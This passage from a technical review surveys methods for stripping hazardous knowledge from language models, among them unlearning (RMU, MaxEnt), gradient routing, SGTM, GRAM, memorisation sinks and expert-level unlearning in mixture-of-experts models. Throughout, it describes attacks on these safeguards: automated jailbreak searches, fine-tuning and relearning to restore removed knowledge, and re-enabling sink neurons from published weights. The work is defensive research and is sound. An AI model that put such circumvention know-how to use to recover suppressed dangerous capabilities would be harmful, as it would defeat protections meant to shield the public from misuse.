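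CIR is the main counterevidence, since it made forgetting last using less than three seconds of processor time per fact. But it removed fewer than 300 separate facts, while Lee and colleagues removed a language and a branch of arithmetic. Nobody has shown that a method using as little processor time as CIR can remove a whole skill.

### When unlearning is enough

Unlearning makes most sense for a company that already has a model, can't afford to rebuild it and lets outsiders send only prompts. Relearning attacks require access to the weights or a way to fine-tune them, which these outsiders lack, so suppression may be enough. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this situation. In one test, an automated search for jailbreaks got the original Yi-34B to answer in fewer than 50 steps, but the unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing.

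That test used only one biology question and one cybersecurity question. Dang and colleagues' explanation for the result is that RMU makes it harder for the search to find which changes to the prompt would help. If so, an attacker who finds prompts in some other way might do better.

The company can keep the original model for approved users, such as virologists and security professionals, and give everyone else the unlearned version, which takes only a short fine-tuning run to produce. Customers who can fine-tune the model through the company's service could bring the knowledge back, but Li and colleagues point out that the company can apply unlearning again before it serves the customised model. The company can no longer do this once it releases the weights.

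## Confining knowledge to chosen parameters during pretraining

Editing and unlearning both start after the dangerous knowledge has spread through the model's weights. Gradient routing is applied during pretraining to concentrate that knowledge in weights the developer can later delete. If every label is correct, data filtering achieves the same result more simply. The case for gradient routing therefore depends mostly on how well it handles labeling errors, especially dangerous text that nobody labeled as dangerous.

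### Choosing which weights learn

Training finds the gradient for each weight by working backwards from the loss. Every number inside the network affects the loss through the later numbers computed from it, so its gradient is a sum of contributions from those later numbers. Cloud and colleagues multiply each contribution by a factor α:

gradient(v) = Σ α(v,u) · gradient(u) · ∂u/∂v.

Here v is one number in the network, the sum runs over every number u that the network computes directly from v, and ∂u/∂v is the rate at which u changes with v. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks a term's contribution, and a negative α reverses it. The developer can choose different values of α for each document or even each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes its predictions, stays the same, so all the parameters help predict a dangerous passage even though training on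 it updates only some of them.

The researchers used this to build a removal procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate. In their main test, they trained a model with 28 million parameters on 400,000 simple children's stories and tried to remove what it learned about trees. The forget set was every story containing "tree", "forest", "woodland" or their plurals, about a fifth of the total.

The researchers added 64 neurons to the MLP in each of the model's first five layers. During training, the new neurons learned normally, but the original neurons in those layers learned less from words typical of the forget stories. "Tree" appeared only in forget stories, so it got a factor of −0.75, which pushed the original neurons to get worse at predicting it. "Bird" was about four times as common in forget stories as in the others and got a factor of about 0.27. Most ordinary words got a factor close to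 1. After training, the researchers deleted the added neurons and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories to repair the damage, usually for no more than two steps.

To imitate imperfect labels, the researchers marked only some of the forget stories and treated the rest as part of the retain set. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an essay in favour of the method, gives approximate results. With half the forget stories marked, gradient routing raised the loss on forget stories by about 0.5 and filtering by about 0.3. With a quarter marked, the increases were about 0.25 and 0.15. With every story marked, filtering was the most robust to retraining on 64 forget stories, and gradient routing was only about as robust as RMU once the researchers had corrected for its general damage to the model.

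That damage was easy to see. Given an opening unrelated to trees, one ablated model wrote that the characters "found the toy under a big, and the boy was very happy", apparently leaving out "tree". Performance on the retain set got worse as the researchers routed more data. The results also depended heavily on which tokens they routed, to which neurons, and with which factors.

Cloud and colleagues also ran a larger test, trying to remove virology knowledge from a model with 700 million parameters. They routed just 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons badly damaged the whole model, raising the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. They then fine-tuned the model briefly on general text and retrained it on two of the biology papers. Afterward, the loss was still 0.18 above its original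 level on biology papers, but only 0.03 above it on general text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the measurement hardly changed the result, so the model had lost more than its ability to predict those tokens.

This comparison was not quite fair, because the repair used varied general text while the retraining repeated the same two papers. The researchers later retrained on ordinary training data, which contains some virology. General loss returned almost to its original level, but loss on biology papers stayed about 0.1 above its own, a small but real effect.

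### Masking weights instead of activations

In December 2025, Shilov and colleagues published a refined version called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). It sets aside a few attention heads and MLP neurons in every transformer block as removable parameters. In their larger model, these were one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each block, or about 4.2 million of the model's 254 million parameters (1.7%).

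SGTM sorts the training text into three groups and treats each differently.

| Training text | Forward pass | Which parameters learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget | All parameters active | Only the removable ones |
| Labelled retain | Removable parameters set to zero | Only the others |
| Unlabelled | All parameters active | All |

The step in the middle row trains the model to work without its removable parameters, so that deleting them later does less harm. This step requires only a sample of text that the developer is confident is harmless. In the tests, a tenth of the ordinary text was enough. The rest went into the unlabelled group, along with any forget text that the labels had missed.

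The original method masked activations, whereas SGTM masks the gradients of the weights. A toy layer shows why this matters. It receives one number, x = 2, and has two neurons: R, which should learn only from retain text, and F, which is removable. Both have an input weight of 1. The output weights are 3 for R and −1 for F, so the layer's output is 2 × 3 − 2 × 1 = 4. Suppose the model is training on labelled forget text, and the loss rises by 0.5 for each unit increase in the output.

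| Gradient for | Ordinary training | R's activation masked | R's weights masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| R's input weight | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R's output weight | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| F's input weight | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| F's output weight | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x, passed back to earlier layers | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

Masking R's activation has two faults. R's output weight still learns from the forget text, because its gradient never passes through the masked point. The gradient passed back to earlier layers also changes sign, so they learn to move x in the wrong direction. Masking the weight gradients avoids both faults, because SGTM computes every gradient correctly and then discards the ones that belong to R.

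The second fault made the first worse. Because masking activations disrupts training, Cloud and colleagues did it in only a few layers, so all the other layers could still learn from forget text. SGTM can mask every layer. When its developers tried activation masking on their Wikipedia data, the finished model was only about as good as a model trained on filtered data was 20% of the way through training.

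### How much Spanish got through

In the first SGTM experiment, the researchers tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters. They trained it on children's stories in English (466 million tokens) and their Spanish translation (718 million tokens), and left a chosen share of the Spanish unlabelled.

With 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the ablated model was almost as bad at Spanish as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. A filter that missed the same 1% left noticeably more Spanish in the model. However, SGTM made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final English loss was about the same as that of the model with the 99% filter after 80% of its training.

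A loss figure doesn't show how much the model learned from the text that escaped labelling. To measure this, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English plus varying amounts of Spanish, and recorded how good each became at Spanish. They then looked up how much Spanish an ordinary model would need to match the ablated one:

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs / unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run.

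The SGTM model trained on Spanish data in which a fifth of the tokens, or 144 million, were unlabelled. After ablation, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 0.965 / 144, or about 0.007. A filter's leakage is 1 by definition, because every token it misses trains the model in the normal way. A filter would need a recall of about 99.87% to let through only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens, whereas the labels in this run had a recall of 80%.

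Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage also fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. If this trend continued, it would address the worry that bigger models learn more from the few documents a filter misses. But the largest model tested is thousands of times smaller than a leading commercial one.

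The figure of 0.007 may also be too low. Deleting parameters can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to certain tokens, which raises the loss even if the model has lost no more knowledge. In their other tests, the researchers corrected for this after ablation by training one adjustment for each token in the vocabulary. They skipped the correction when they measured leakage, to keep the comparison across model sizes simple.

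### Absorption

Unlabelled text can update every weight in an SGTM model. Cloud and colleagues proposed that leakage is still low because of a process they call absorption. The removable parameters first learn about the subject from labelled forget text. They are also active on related unlabelled text and help to predict it. This leaves less error for the rest of the model to correct, so the rest learns less about the subject.

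In the toy layer where neuron D holds the virology knowledge, the right answer has a probability of 87% with D active and 25% with D switched off. Training pushes up the right answer's score in proportion to how far its probability falls short of 100%, which is 13 points with D active and 75 with D off. The push on the other neurons is therefore about a sixth as strong when D is active.

This also explains why the removable part has to be active on unlabelled text. Cloud and colleagues used the stories about trees to test DEMix, the earlier design with a separate expert for each source of text. Only one of its experts runs at a time, so unlabelled forget stories went to the retain expert, which had to learn about trees by itself. Unless every forget story was labelled, deleting the forget expert removed none of this knowledge. The model did better on forget stories without it, because the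 retain expert had seen far more text.

Absorption can extend beyond the text that a developer routes. In a model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed one token, "California", to a single position in the list of numbers that passes between layers. After training, the tokens most closely tied to that position included "Oregon", "Colorado", "Texas" and "Sacramento", none of which they had routed. This spread helps when labels are incomplete, but the removable part can also absorb related knowledge that the developer wanted to keep.

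The SGTM researchers looked for absorption in the gradients. They took a model trained with perfect labels, gave it English and Spanish test stories with all masking turned off, and measured how strongly each story would update each group of parameters, relative to the size of that group's weights. Spanish stories mostly updated the removable parameters, and English stories mostly updated the others. The removable parameters also received much stronger updates from Spanish than from English.

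The other half of the result is weaker. The parameters meant for English received only slightly larger updates from English than from Spanish. Judging by update size, a fair amount of Spanish should have leaked into them, but the leakage test found very little. The researchers suggest that the direction of an update matters as well as its size, and they leave this for future work. They also measured the gradients in a finished model, where Spanish was already confined to its intended parameters, so these measurements show that absorption can sustain itself but not how it begins.

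### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Spanish is an easy target because its words rarely appear in English stories. In a second experiment, the researchers tried a harder target, removing a model's knowledge of biology. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and biology made up 3.7% of the text. They added no label noise because the labels already contained some. Each article was assigned only one topic, so an article filed under medicine counted as medicine however much biology it contained.

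The researchers compared SGTM with two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and the earth and environment. To make the losses easier to interpret, the researchers converted each one into a compute penalty. A penalty of 95% means an ordinary model could match the result with 5% of the training compute.

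| Method | Penalty on biology | Penalty on medicine, chemistry and environment | Penalty on general knowledge | Fine-tuning steps to regain biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

SGTM removed the most biology and kept much more of the related subjects than the strict filter did. The filtered models have negative penalties on general knowledge, meaning they improved, because they received the same amount of training on less varied text and so saw more of everything that remained. SGTM did not improve in this way. The researchers emphasise its penalty on general knowledge, which they report as 5% in one place and 6% in another.

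The 38% penalty on related subjects seems more important, because a doctor or chemist using the model would notice it far more than a 5% loss on history or geography. Even the weak filter had a 7% penalty on related subjects, so some loss is unavoidable, but SGTM's was more than five times as large. The experiment can't show how much of the difference came from losing biology that the weak filter had missed and how much came from losing medicine and chemistry worth keeping. When the researchers repeated the test with military history as the target, SGTM again produced stronger forgetting than either filter and a higher loss on the text to be kept.

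They also checked whether a few extreme tokens accounted for the high biology loss after ablation. Losses had risen moderately across many tokens, as one would expect if the model had lost knowledge generally.

### Retraining the ablated model

The last column of the table comes from a relearning test. The researchers fine-tuned all of each model's parameters on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an unfiltered model. The model unlearned with RMU took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens. The ablated SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each took 350 steps, or about 92 million biology tokens.

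That is seven times as many steps as RMU needed, but the weak filter did nearly as well, and this ratio can vary widely. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, retraining a 1.8-billion-parameter model on medicine took 1.5 times as much text after document filtering as after RMU, and 13 times as much when the developer had replaced individual medical tokens with blanks. RMU is therefore easy to beat, and a filter applied to the same data is a more useful comparison.

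On that comparison, SGTM's lead over the weak filter was only 25 steps, and some of it may have come from general damage, because a model that is worse at everything can take longer to retrain. To test this, the researchers ran an appendix experiment in which they stopped training the filtered models early, when they were no better on general knowledge than the SGTM model, and then fine-tuned them. SGTM then took about as many steps as the weak filter, and the later part of its curve was the same.

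Early in the fine-tuning, biology knowledge returned faster in the SGTM model than in the weakly filtered one. The researchers infer that SGTM had erased some of the knowledge only superficially. So part of its higher biology loss in the table came from suppressing knowledge rather than removing it, and an attacker with the weights could reverse that part quickly. The rest was about as durable as the effect of leaving out the biology articles. SGTM is still much harder to undo than unlearning, but these results do not show that it is harder to undo than filtering.

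### What small models can't settle

Both SGTM models were too small to give meaningful scores on WMDP, so all the evidence comes from their loss, which measures how well they predict text. Loss is a reasonable guide to knowledge, but it doesn't measure whether a model could help someone through a dangerous procedure. Biology made up a larger share of the training data than weapons knowledge would in practice, so the removable parameters had plenty to learn from. The models also had a simple architecture, whereas many modern models are mixtures of experts.

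The settings used for the main results also pose a problem for a developer who hopes to offer the complete model to trusted users. The model was poor at biology even before ablation, with a compute penalty of 85%, apparently because the 1.7% of its parameters that could learn from the biology articles were too few to learn the subject well. The researchers then increased the removable neurons from 64 to 256 per block and let biology text also update the embeddings and the MLP output weights. This looser masking improved the complete model, reducing the penalty before ablation to 30%, but it left more biology behind after ablation, when the penalty was 88% compared with 99% under the stricter settings.

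Gradient routing also has to be applied while the model is learning the subject, so a company can't use it on a finished model. REX, a later method, is designed to move knowledge into removable experts after pretraining.

### Routing or filtering when labels are poor

*Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* argues that a capable model will learn dangerous facts from mislabelled text whenever those facts help to predict it. After filtering, the model can only store them in its general parameters. With routing, the removable part already holds them, so training puts little pressure on the general parameters to learn them too. The essay adds that the removable part must be large enough to hold the knowledge.

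A commenter on the essay doubted this and gave a 63% chance that the rest of the network would still learn the unwanted behaviour, because gradients flowing back through the removable part would train the earlier layers. SGTM prevents this for labelled text by masking the general weights in every layer. Gradients from unlabelled text can still train those weights, so the defence there depends entirely on absorption. The leakage test is the best evidence that absorption is strong enough, at least for Spanish in a very small model.

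The SGTM researchers also tested labels with a full range of errors, including English stories wrongly marked as Spanish. Filtering matched SGTM's forgetting only when the labels caught every Spanish story, and SGTM's advantage was greatest when they caught between 40% and 80%. SGTM reduced English performance most, relative to filtering, when the labels were good, which is also when a developer needs it least. Roland and colleagues later saw a similar advantage with half their data labelled. After ablation, the model's remaining performance on the forget data matched that of a baseline trained with 60% of the compute, against 85% for filtering. They have not directly tested whether absorption is the reason.

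The main counterevidence is that a developer with a poor classifier can often improve it, or use it more cautiously by removing far more text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that labels don't have to be very good to train a useful classifier. Token classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents were only slightly worse than those trained on token labels. When a token classifier built on a model with 13 million parameters labelled the training data for one built on a model with 224 million, the larger classifier became more accurate than the smaller one. Document classifiers trained in the same way were less accurate than the classifiers that labelled their data.

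In the Wikipedia experiment, the strict filter represented this cautious approach. It lost more medicine and chemistry knowledge than SGTM and still left more biology knowledge. But it discarded whole articles by topic, which is a very crude way to raise recall. A token filter with a low threshold might have kept most of the medicine knowledge, but the SGTM experiments didn't include one, and the token-filtering experiments didn't include gradient routing. Until someone tests both methods on the same data, the evidence that routing beats filtering under label noise applies only to document filters.

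The kind of document the labels miss also matters. In the Spanish experiment, the unlabelled stories were a random sample, so they closely resembled the labelled ones, which should be the best case for absorption. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as a dangerous method described in unfamiliar terms. If the removable parameters don't help to predict that text, the general ones will learn from it, just as they would if a filter had missed it. The biology in Wikipedia's medical articles was a more realistic miss, and SGTM handled it fairly well, though the model also lost some medical knowledge.

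The strongest reason to keep working on routing may be a shortage of good labellers. The token-filtering researchers labelled their data with AI models far more capable than the ones they were training, which they point out a company training a leading model can't do. If the best available classifier misses much of the dangerous material, absorption offers some protection that a filter can't. If a classifier with very high recall is available, filtering is the better choice for a single public model, because it gives the same durability without the loss of general knowledge.

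## Building several removable modules into one model

SGTM gives a model one removable part, but a company may have trusted customers that need different dual-use knowledge, such as a virology laboratory and a software security firm. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), a method that Roland and colleagues published in July 2026, builds a separate removable module for each subject in a single training run.

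### How GRAM divides the learning

To apply GRAM, a developer starts with an untrained transformer and adds small MLPs, or modules, to every block, one for each dual-use subject. The block's main MLP, called the core, is always on. With four subjects, the layer computes

output = core(x) + m₁ · module₁(x) + … + m₄ · module₄(x),

where x is the list of numbers for the current token and each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. In their conference abstract, Roland and colleagues describe the method as a mixture of experts, but it has no learned router. During training, the label on the text determines which modules are on. Afterwards, the developer chooses.

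When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help to predict the next token. Every batch of this text updates the module, but only some batches update the core, the attention heads and the other weights that all subjects share. Every batch of general text updates these shared weights. Sometimes one randomly chosen module is also on, and the batch updates it too. A module that is off doesn't affect the prediction and doesn't change.

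Three settings control how well this separates the subjects.

| Setting | Meaning | Effect of raising it |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary spread | Share of dual-use batches from which the shared weights also learn | The model learns each subject better, but more of it ends up outside the module |
| Core robustness | Share of general batches with a random module on | General performance depends less on which modules are on, up to a point |
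| Auxiliary factor | How often training draws on each subject's text | The module gets more practice, and the model sees less general text |

In the main experiment on real subjects, the auxiliary spread was 0.5, so the general weights learned from about half of the dual-use batches. Anthropic's summary describes these weights as frozen while the model trains on dual-use text, but that is strictly true only when the spread is zero.

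### Compute ratio

Roland and colleagues report nearly all their results as compute ratios, which compare a model with a baseline of similar size that trained normally on all the data:

compute ratio = baseline training steps needed to reach the model's loss / baseline training steps in total.

Suppose the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and its virology loss after *s* steps is 10 × s^(−0.1). The loss is 4.19 after 6,000 steps and 3.98 at the end. A modular model with a virology loss of 4.19 therefore has a compute ratio of 6,000 / 10,000 = 0.60, which means it predicts virology text as well as the baseline did after 60% of its training. The last 40% of training lowers the loss by only 5%, so a small difference in loss can make a large difference to the compute ratio.

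This measure is one minus the compute penalty used in the SGTM experiments, so a ratio of 0.60 would be a 40% penalty. Removal should be judged against a filtered model's score rather than zero, because general text alone teaches a model much of what it needs to predict a virology paper. A 40% penalty therefore doesn't necessarily mean poor removal, even though SGTM's penalty on biology was 99%.

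Roland and colleagues calculated every compute ratio from next-token loss. They did not test whether their models could answer virology questions or help someone carry out a procedure.

### LoRA adapters and MaxEnt

One of the main alternatives to GRAM is to train a filtered model once and then add each subject back with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the model's weights and trains a small addition, called an adapter, to some of its matrices. In the 800-million-parameter models, each MLP matrix had about 10 million weights and its adapter about 1 million. The researchers trained a base model on general text only, then trained one adapter per subject on a mixture of that subject's text and general text. Deleting an adapter leaves a base model that was never trained on the labelled dual-use text, so if the labels are perfect, LoRA removes a subject as securely as filtering does.

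They also tested MaxEnt, an unlearning method for finished models. It comes from Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, who wanted a model to treat the forget set as an untrained model would, by guessing at random. MaxEnt minimises

L = α · E[KL(P ‖ U)] + L_retain,

where P is the model's probabilities for the next token of a forget-set text, U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and KL measures how far P is from U. The average E runs over the tokens of the forget set, α sets the strength of the unlearning, and L_retain is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. The KL term can't fall below zero, so MaxEnt has the stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

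MaxEnt is a reasonable choice to represent unlearning. When Yuan and colleagues used it to make an 8-billion-parameter Llama model forget 20 real people, the average score on five general tests fell from 56.6% to 52.9%. With versions of gradient ascent and NPO, the average fell below 40%.

### Children's stories

The first GRAM experiment used a 26-million-parameter model and about 2 million short stories, each labelled with one of 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave four topics their own modules: deadlines, alien encounters, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The table gives compute ratios averaged over the choices of which topics to keep. For the last column, the researchers retrained each model for 75 steps on 128 text sequences from each removed topic.

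| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM was within about 0.02 of filtering in every column, although filtering required five separate training runs. Retraining raised the scores of both GRAM and filtering on the removed topics by about 0.09. It brought MaxEnt almost back to the baseline, so MaxEnt had mostly suppressed the topics rather than removed them. LoRA scored lower than filtering on the removed topics, but it was also worse at general stories, so those low scores may partly reflect a weaker model.

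DEMix scored lowest on the removed topics only because it did poorly on everything. It has no core MLP, so each expert has to learn basic language from its own stories, and the four chosen topics had too few stories for that. Gururangan and colleagues designed DEMix for eight large sources, the smallest with about 700 million words, and assumed that every expert would have plenty of text. DEMix predicted text from those sources at least as well, on average, as a standard model did. Dangerous knowledge makes up a tiny share of ordinary training data, so DEMix is poorly suited to it.

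The topics that GRAM removed were noticeably missing from its writing. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes to a strange whirring sound outside. The model had him meet a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and find tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

Raising the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 improved performance on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but also on removed topics, from 0.69 to 0.89. After retraining, performance on removed topics reached 0.97 with the spread at 1, so separating them had achieved almost nothing. With core robustness at 0, the model scored 0.98 on general stories with every module off but 0.87 with one on. Middle values gave about 0.93 in both cases. At 1, the score with every module off fell to 0.79 because the core had never trained on general stories without a module and had come to depend on one.

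The researchers also increased the number of separate topics from 4 to 20 without changing the amount of training. Scores stayed near 0.88 for general performance and near 0.90 for the topics that were kept. Scores on removed topics rose modestly, within a range of 0.65 to 0.74, probably because each module had less text to learn from.

### Four real subjects

For the second experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data, on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. The general text included ordinary scientific papers so that a model without virology would not do badly on virology papers just because it had never seen the format.

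GRAM and LoRA both came close to matching filtering on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, using one training run's worth of computing compared with five for filtering. In example sentences that the researchers chose, deleting a GRAM module raised the loss mainly on specialised words such as "fission" and left common words almost unaffected.

Roland and colleagues report that GRAM and LoRA did better than filtering on the kept subjects. They suggest that GRAM benefited from learning several specialised subjects together, while each filtered model learned at most one. The comparison may also have favoured GRAM because its training used the dual-use text three or four times as often as that text's share of the data would imply.

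To test how durable the removal was, the researchers fine-tuned each model on about 0.5 million tokens per removed subject, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM, LoRA and filtering resisted this about equally well, while MaxEnt again lost most of its effect. The longest attacks in *Deep Ignorance* used nearly 600 times as many tokens, so this result shows only that GRAM is about as good as filtering against a weak attacker.

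Given these results, a developer with good labels has little reason to prefer GRAM to LoRA, which is simpler and keeps labelled dual-use text away from the base model. The researchers point out that the setting favoured LoRA. Small adapters can learn 40 million tokens of text in a single pass, but they might not have the capacity for a much larger subject.

The type of module doesn't explain any difference between the two methods. In models with 100 million parameters, the researchers swapped the modules, training LoRA adapters with GRAM's procedure and adding small MLPs to a filtered model with LoRA's procedure. Each procedure gave similar results with either type of module.

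### Turning on more than one module

A capability profile is the set of removable capabilities left on in a given deployment. Four modules that can each be turned on or off independently give 2⁴ = 16 profiles from one training run. A developer using filtering would need a separate run for each profile.

This works only if the modules don't interfere with each other, and GRAM did better than LoRA at avoiding interference. With all four GRAM modules on, the model was as good at virology as with only the virology module on, even though it had never trained with all four on at once. Performance fell in every category when all four LoRA adapters were on. One possible reason is that GRAM occasionally trains each module on general text, where the module has to avoid disrupting the core, but Roland and colleagues say they can't clearly explain the difference. Their main tests cover the profiles with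 no module, one module or all four. The ten profiles with two or three modules on are likely to work too, though a developer would need to check them.

A module can be partly switched on. When the researchers multiplied a module's output by a number between 0 and 1, the model's performance on the module's subject rose steadily with the number, and its general performance stayed the same. LoRA adapters allowed the same control.

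### When half the labels are missing

GRAM's other advantage over LoRA appeared when the researchers hid the labels on half the training data. LoRA, like filtering, has to treat unlabelled text as general text, while GRAM trains on it with every module on, as SGTM does. With its modules deleted, GRAM had a compute ratio of 0.60 on the removed subjects, while LoRA's was 0.85, no better than filtering's. GRAM's general performance was slightly lower, at 0.96 against 0.99.

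This gap, which Roland and colleagues attribute to absorption, is the strongest argument for choosing GRAM over LoRA. But it comes from one experiment with 400-million-parameter models. To make the design work, the researchers had to shrink each module from about 10% of the baseline MLP's size to 1.25%. They also hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier's mistakes aren't random.

The score of 0.60 was also measured before any retraining. Some of SGTM's forgetting turned out to be superficial when the model was fine-tuned, and the same could be true here. In a longer discussion of the work, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues call their two results in GRAM's favour "isolated experiments" that might not hold in other settings.

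### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

To test whether the separation would hold in larger models, Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They increased the general training text with model size, from about 1 billion to 99 billion tokens, and kept the dual-use text at 1% of the general text. At each size, they compared GRAM and LoRA, with only the virology module left on, to a model trained only on general text and virology text.

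Both methods' results stayed close to those of filtering throughout. Compute ratios on the removed subjects fell as the models grew, while those on general text stayed near the baseline. The researchers suggest this is because a small model gets most of its ability on any subject from general patterns of language, which filtering doesn't remove, while a larger model has already learned those patterns, so more of its improvement comes from knowledge specific to the subject.

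Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects, including virology, even though the compute ratio falls as models grow. The ratio compares each model with a baseline of its own size, and larger baselines are much better. A developer worried about what a model can help someone do needs to measure its absolute ability, because a 5-billion-parameter model could have a lower ratio than a small model and still be more dangerous.

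The larger models also recovered less when the researchers retrained them. Anthropic describes this as attacks becoming relatively harder and more expensive with scale. However, the attacker had 0.5 million tokens at every model size. That equals about 22% of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only 0.2% of the largest model's. Because the attack became weaker relative to the original training, the trend can't show how an attacker whose resources also grew would have done.

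A software fix also affected the result for the largest model. The software for the smaller GRAM runs combined batches in a way that weakened learning in the modules, so the researchers compensated by using dual-use text more often. They fixed the software for the 5-billion-parameter run but forgot to undo the compensation, so its virology score with the module on was higher than they had intended. In a check at 200 million parameters, the fix alone raised performance on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11 and hardly changed performance on removed ones, which supports their explanation. The trend is also less certain at the two largest sizes because the researchers trained each only once.

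### Isolating a single document

GRAM needs a separate module for every subject, which is practical for a handful of broad subjects but not for millions of individual documents. *Memorization Sinks* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2025) studies how to remove individual passages that a model has memorised because they appeared many times in its training data.

An initial experiment used a strict form of gradient masking, in which repeated passages could update only designated neurons. The model got worse overall because its other neurons learned nothing from those passages. Deleting the designated neurons did further damage, because the rest of the model had always trained with them on and relied on them. GRAM's core showed the same dependence when core robustness was set to 1. At lower settings, GRAM avoids this by training the core on much of the general text with every module off.

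Ghosal and colleagues instead let the shared neurons learn from all the text. They also gave each passage its own set of "sink" neurons, which were off for most other passages. Training on other text keeps overwriting what the shared neurons have memorised, but it disturbs a passage's sink neurons much less. Memorised wording therefore builds up in the sink neurons, while the shared neurons learn patterns common to many passages.

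In models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, deleting the sinks closed at least half the gap in loss between memorised and new stories. General performance did not suffer, but much of the memorisation may have remained. The method also depends on identifying a passage each time it recurs. In smaller tests, it still worked when 10% of the repeats were misidentified, but much less well at 50%.

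Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, extended the idea to whole sources of text. They trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 6 million Wikipedia articles, treating each article as a separate source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, and each article used 100 of the sink neurons. A random-number generator seeded with the article's title picked those 100, so two articles had about one sink neuron in common per layer on average.

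To "remove" an article, the researchers ran the model with the sinks of the most similar other article. The model lost most facts that appeared only in the removed article but kept facts that also appeared in other articles. A model retrained without the article behaved much the same way. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged both kinds of fact at similar rates.

Another experiment used a larger target, the seven Harry Potter books, with the rest of the training text divided into 5,000 groups by topic. With the books' sinks off, the model relearned the books as slowly as a model that had never been trained on them learned them. When the books were instead unlearned with negative preference optimization (NPO), fine-tuning reversed the unlearning within ten steps.

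This approach suits copyright or privacy requests better than dangerous knowledge. The shared neurons are meant to keep what many sources have in common, and a field like virology is spread over thousands of articles. Removing any one article would leave the field intact, so a developer would have to define all of virology as one source before training. The shared neurons could still learn virology from any text left out of that source. Roland and colleagues point out that GRAM, by contrast, limits how much the shared weights learn from dual-use text.

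Turning off an article's sinks also leaves the knowledge in the weights. If the weights were public, anyone who knew the selection rule could use the article's title to find its sink neurons and turn them back on. A developer could prevent this by setting those neurons' weights to zero, but about 75,000 other articles use each of them.

Neither GRAM nor the sink models have gone through the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. That training updates the weights and could weaken or strengthen the separation. Ghosal and colleagues suggest penalizing changes that disturb where the model has stored its knowledge, but have not tried it.

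## Moving knowledge into removable experts after pretraining

Gradient routing and GRAM are applied while a model is training, but most developers start from a model that is already pretrained. Many such models are mixtures of experts, whose weights come in separate pieces that a developer can add or delete. REX, the most ambitious attempt to use this structure, removes more knowledge than unlearning alone, but fine-tuning on unrelated text still restores much of it.

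### How a mixture of experts routes a token

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces the single MLP in a transformer block with many smaller ones, the experts. For each token, a router gives every expert a score, keeps the K experts with the highest scores, and combines their outputs:

output = Σ g_i · E_i(x), where g_i = e^(s_i) / Σ e^(s_j).

Here x is the token's list of numbers, E_i(x) is the output of expert *i* and s_i is its score. Both sums run over the K chosen experts. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and K is 2, the first two get weights of 73% and 27%, and the other two don't run. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and runs eight per layer for each token, so it uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

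Ordinary training produces some specialisation among the experts. In *SEUF*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that when the model DeepSeek-V2-Lite processed hazardous text from the WMDP forget set, about six to nine of the 64 experts in each layer received most of the tokens.

### Unlearning that only changes the route

Zhuang and colleagues applied four standard unlearning methods to two MoE models and found that the models lost far more general ability than ordinary ones did. They traced the problem to the router. In the example above, unlearning might lower the first expert's score from 2 to −2. The router would then pick the second and third experts, and the model would fail the hazardous question even though the first expert's knowledge was intact. Meanwhile, unlearning would keep damaging experts that never held the target knowledge. Freezing the router doesn't prevent this,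 because changes in one layer alter the input to the next layer's router.

Their remedy, the Selected-Expert Unlearning Framework (SEUF), finds the one expert in the whole model with the highest average weight on forget-set text. It updates only that expert and its router, and adds a penalty to keep the router choosing it:

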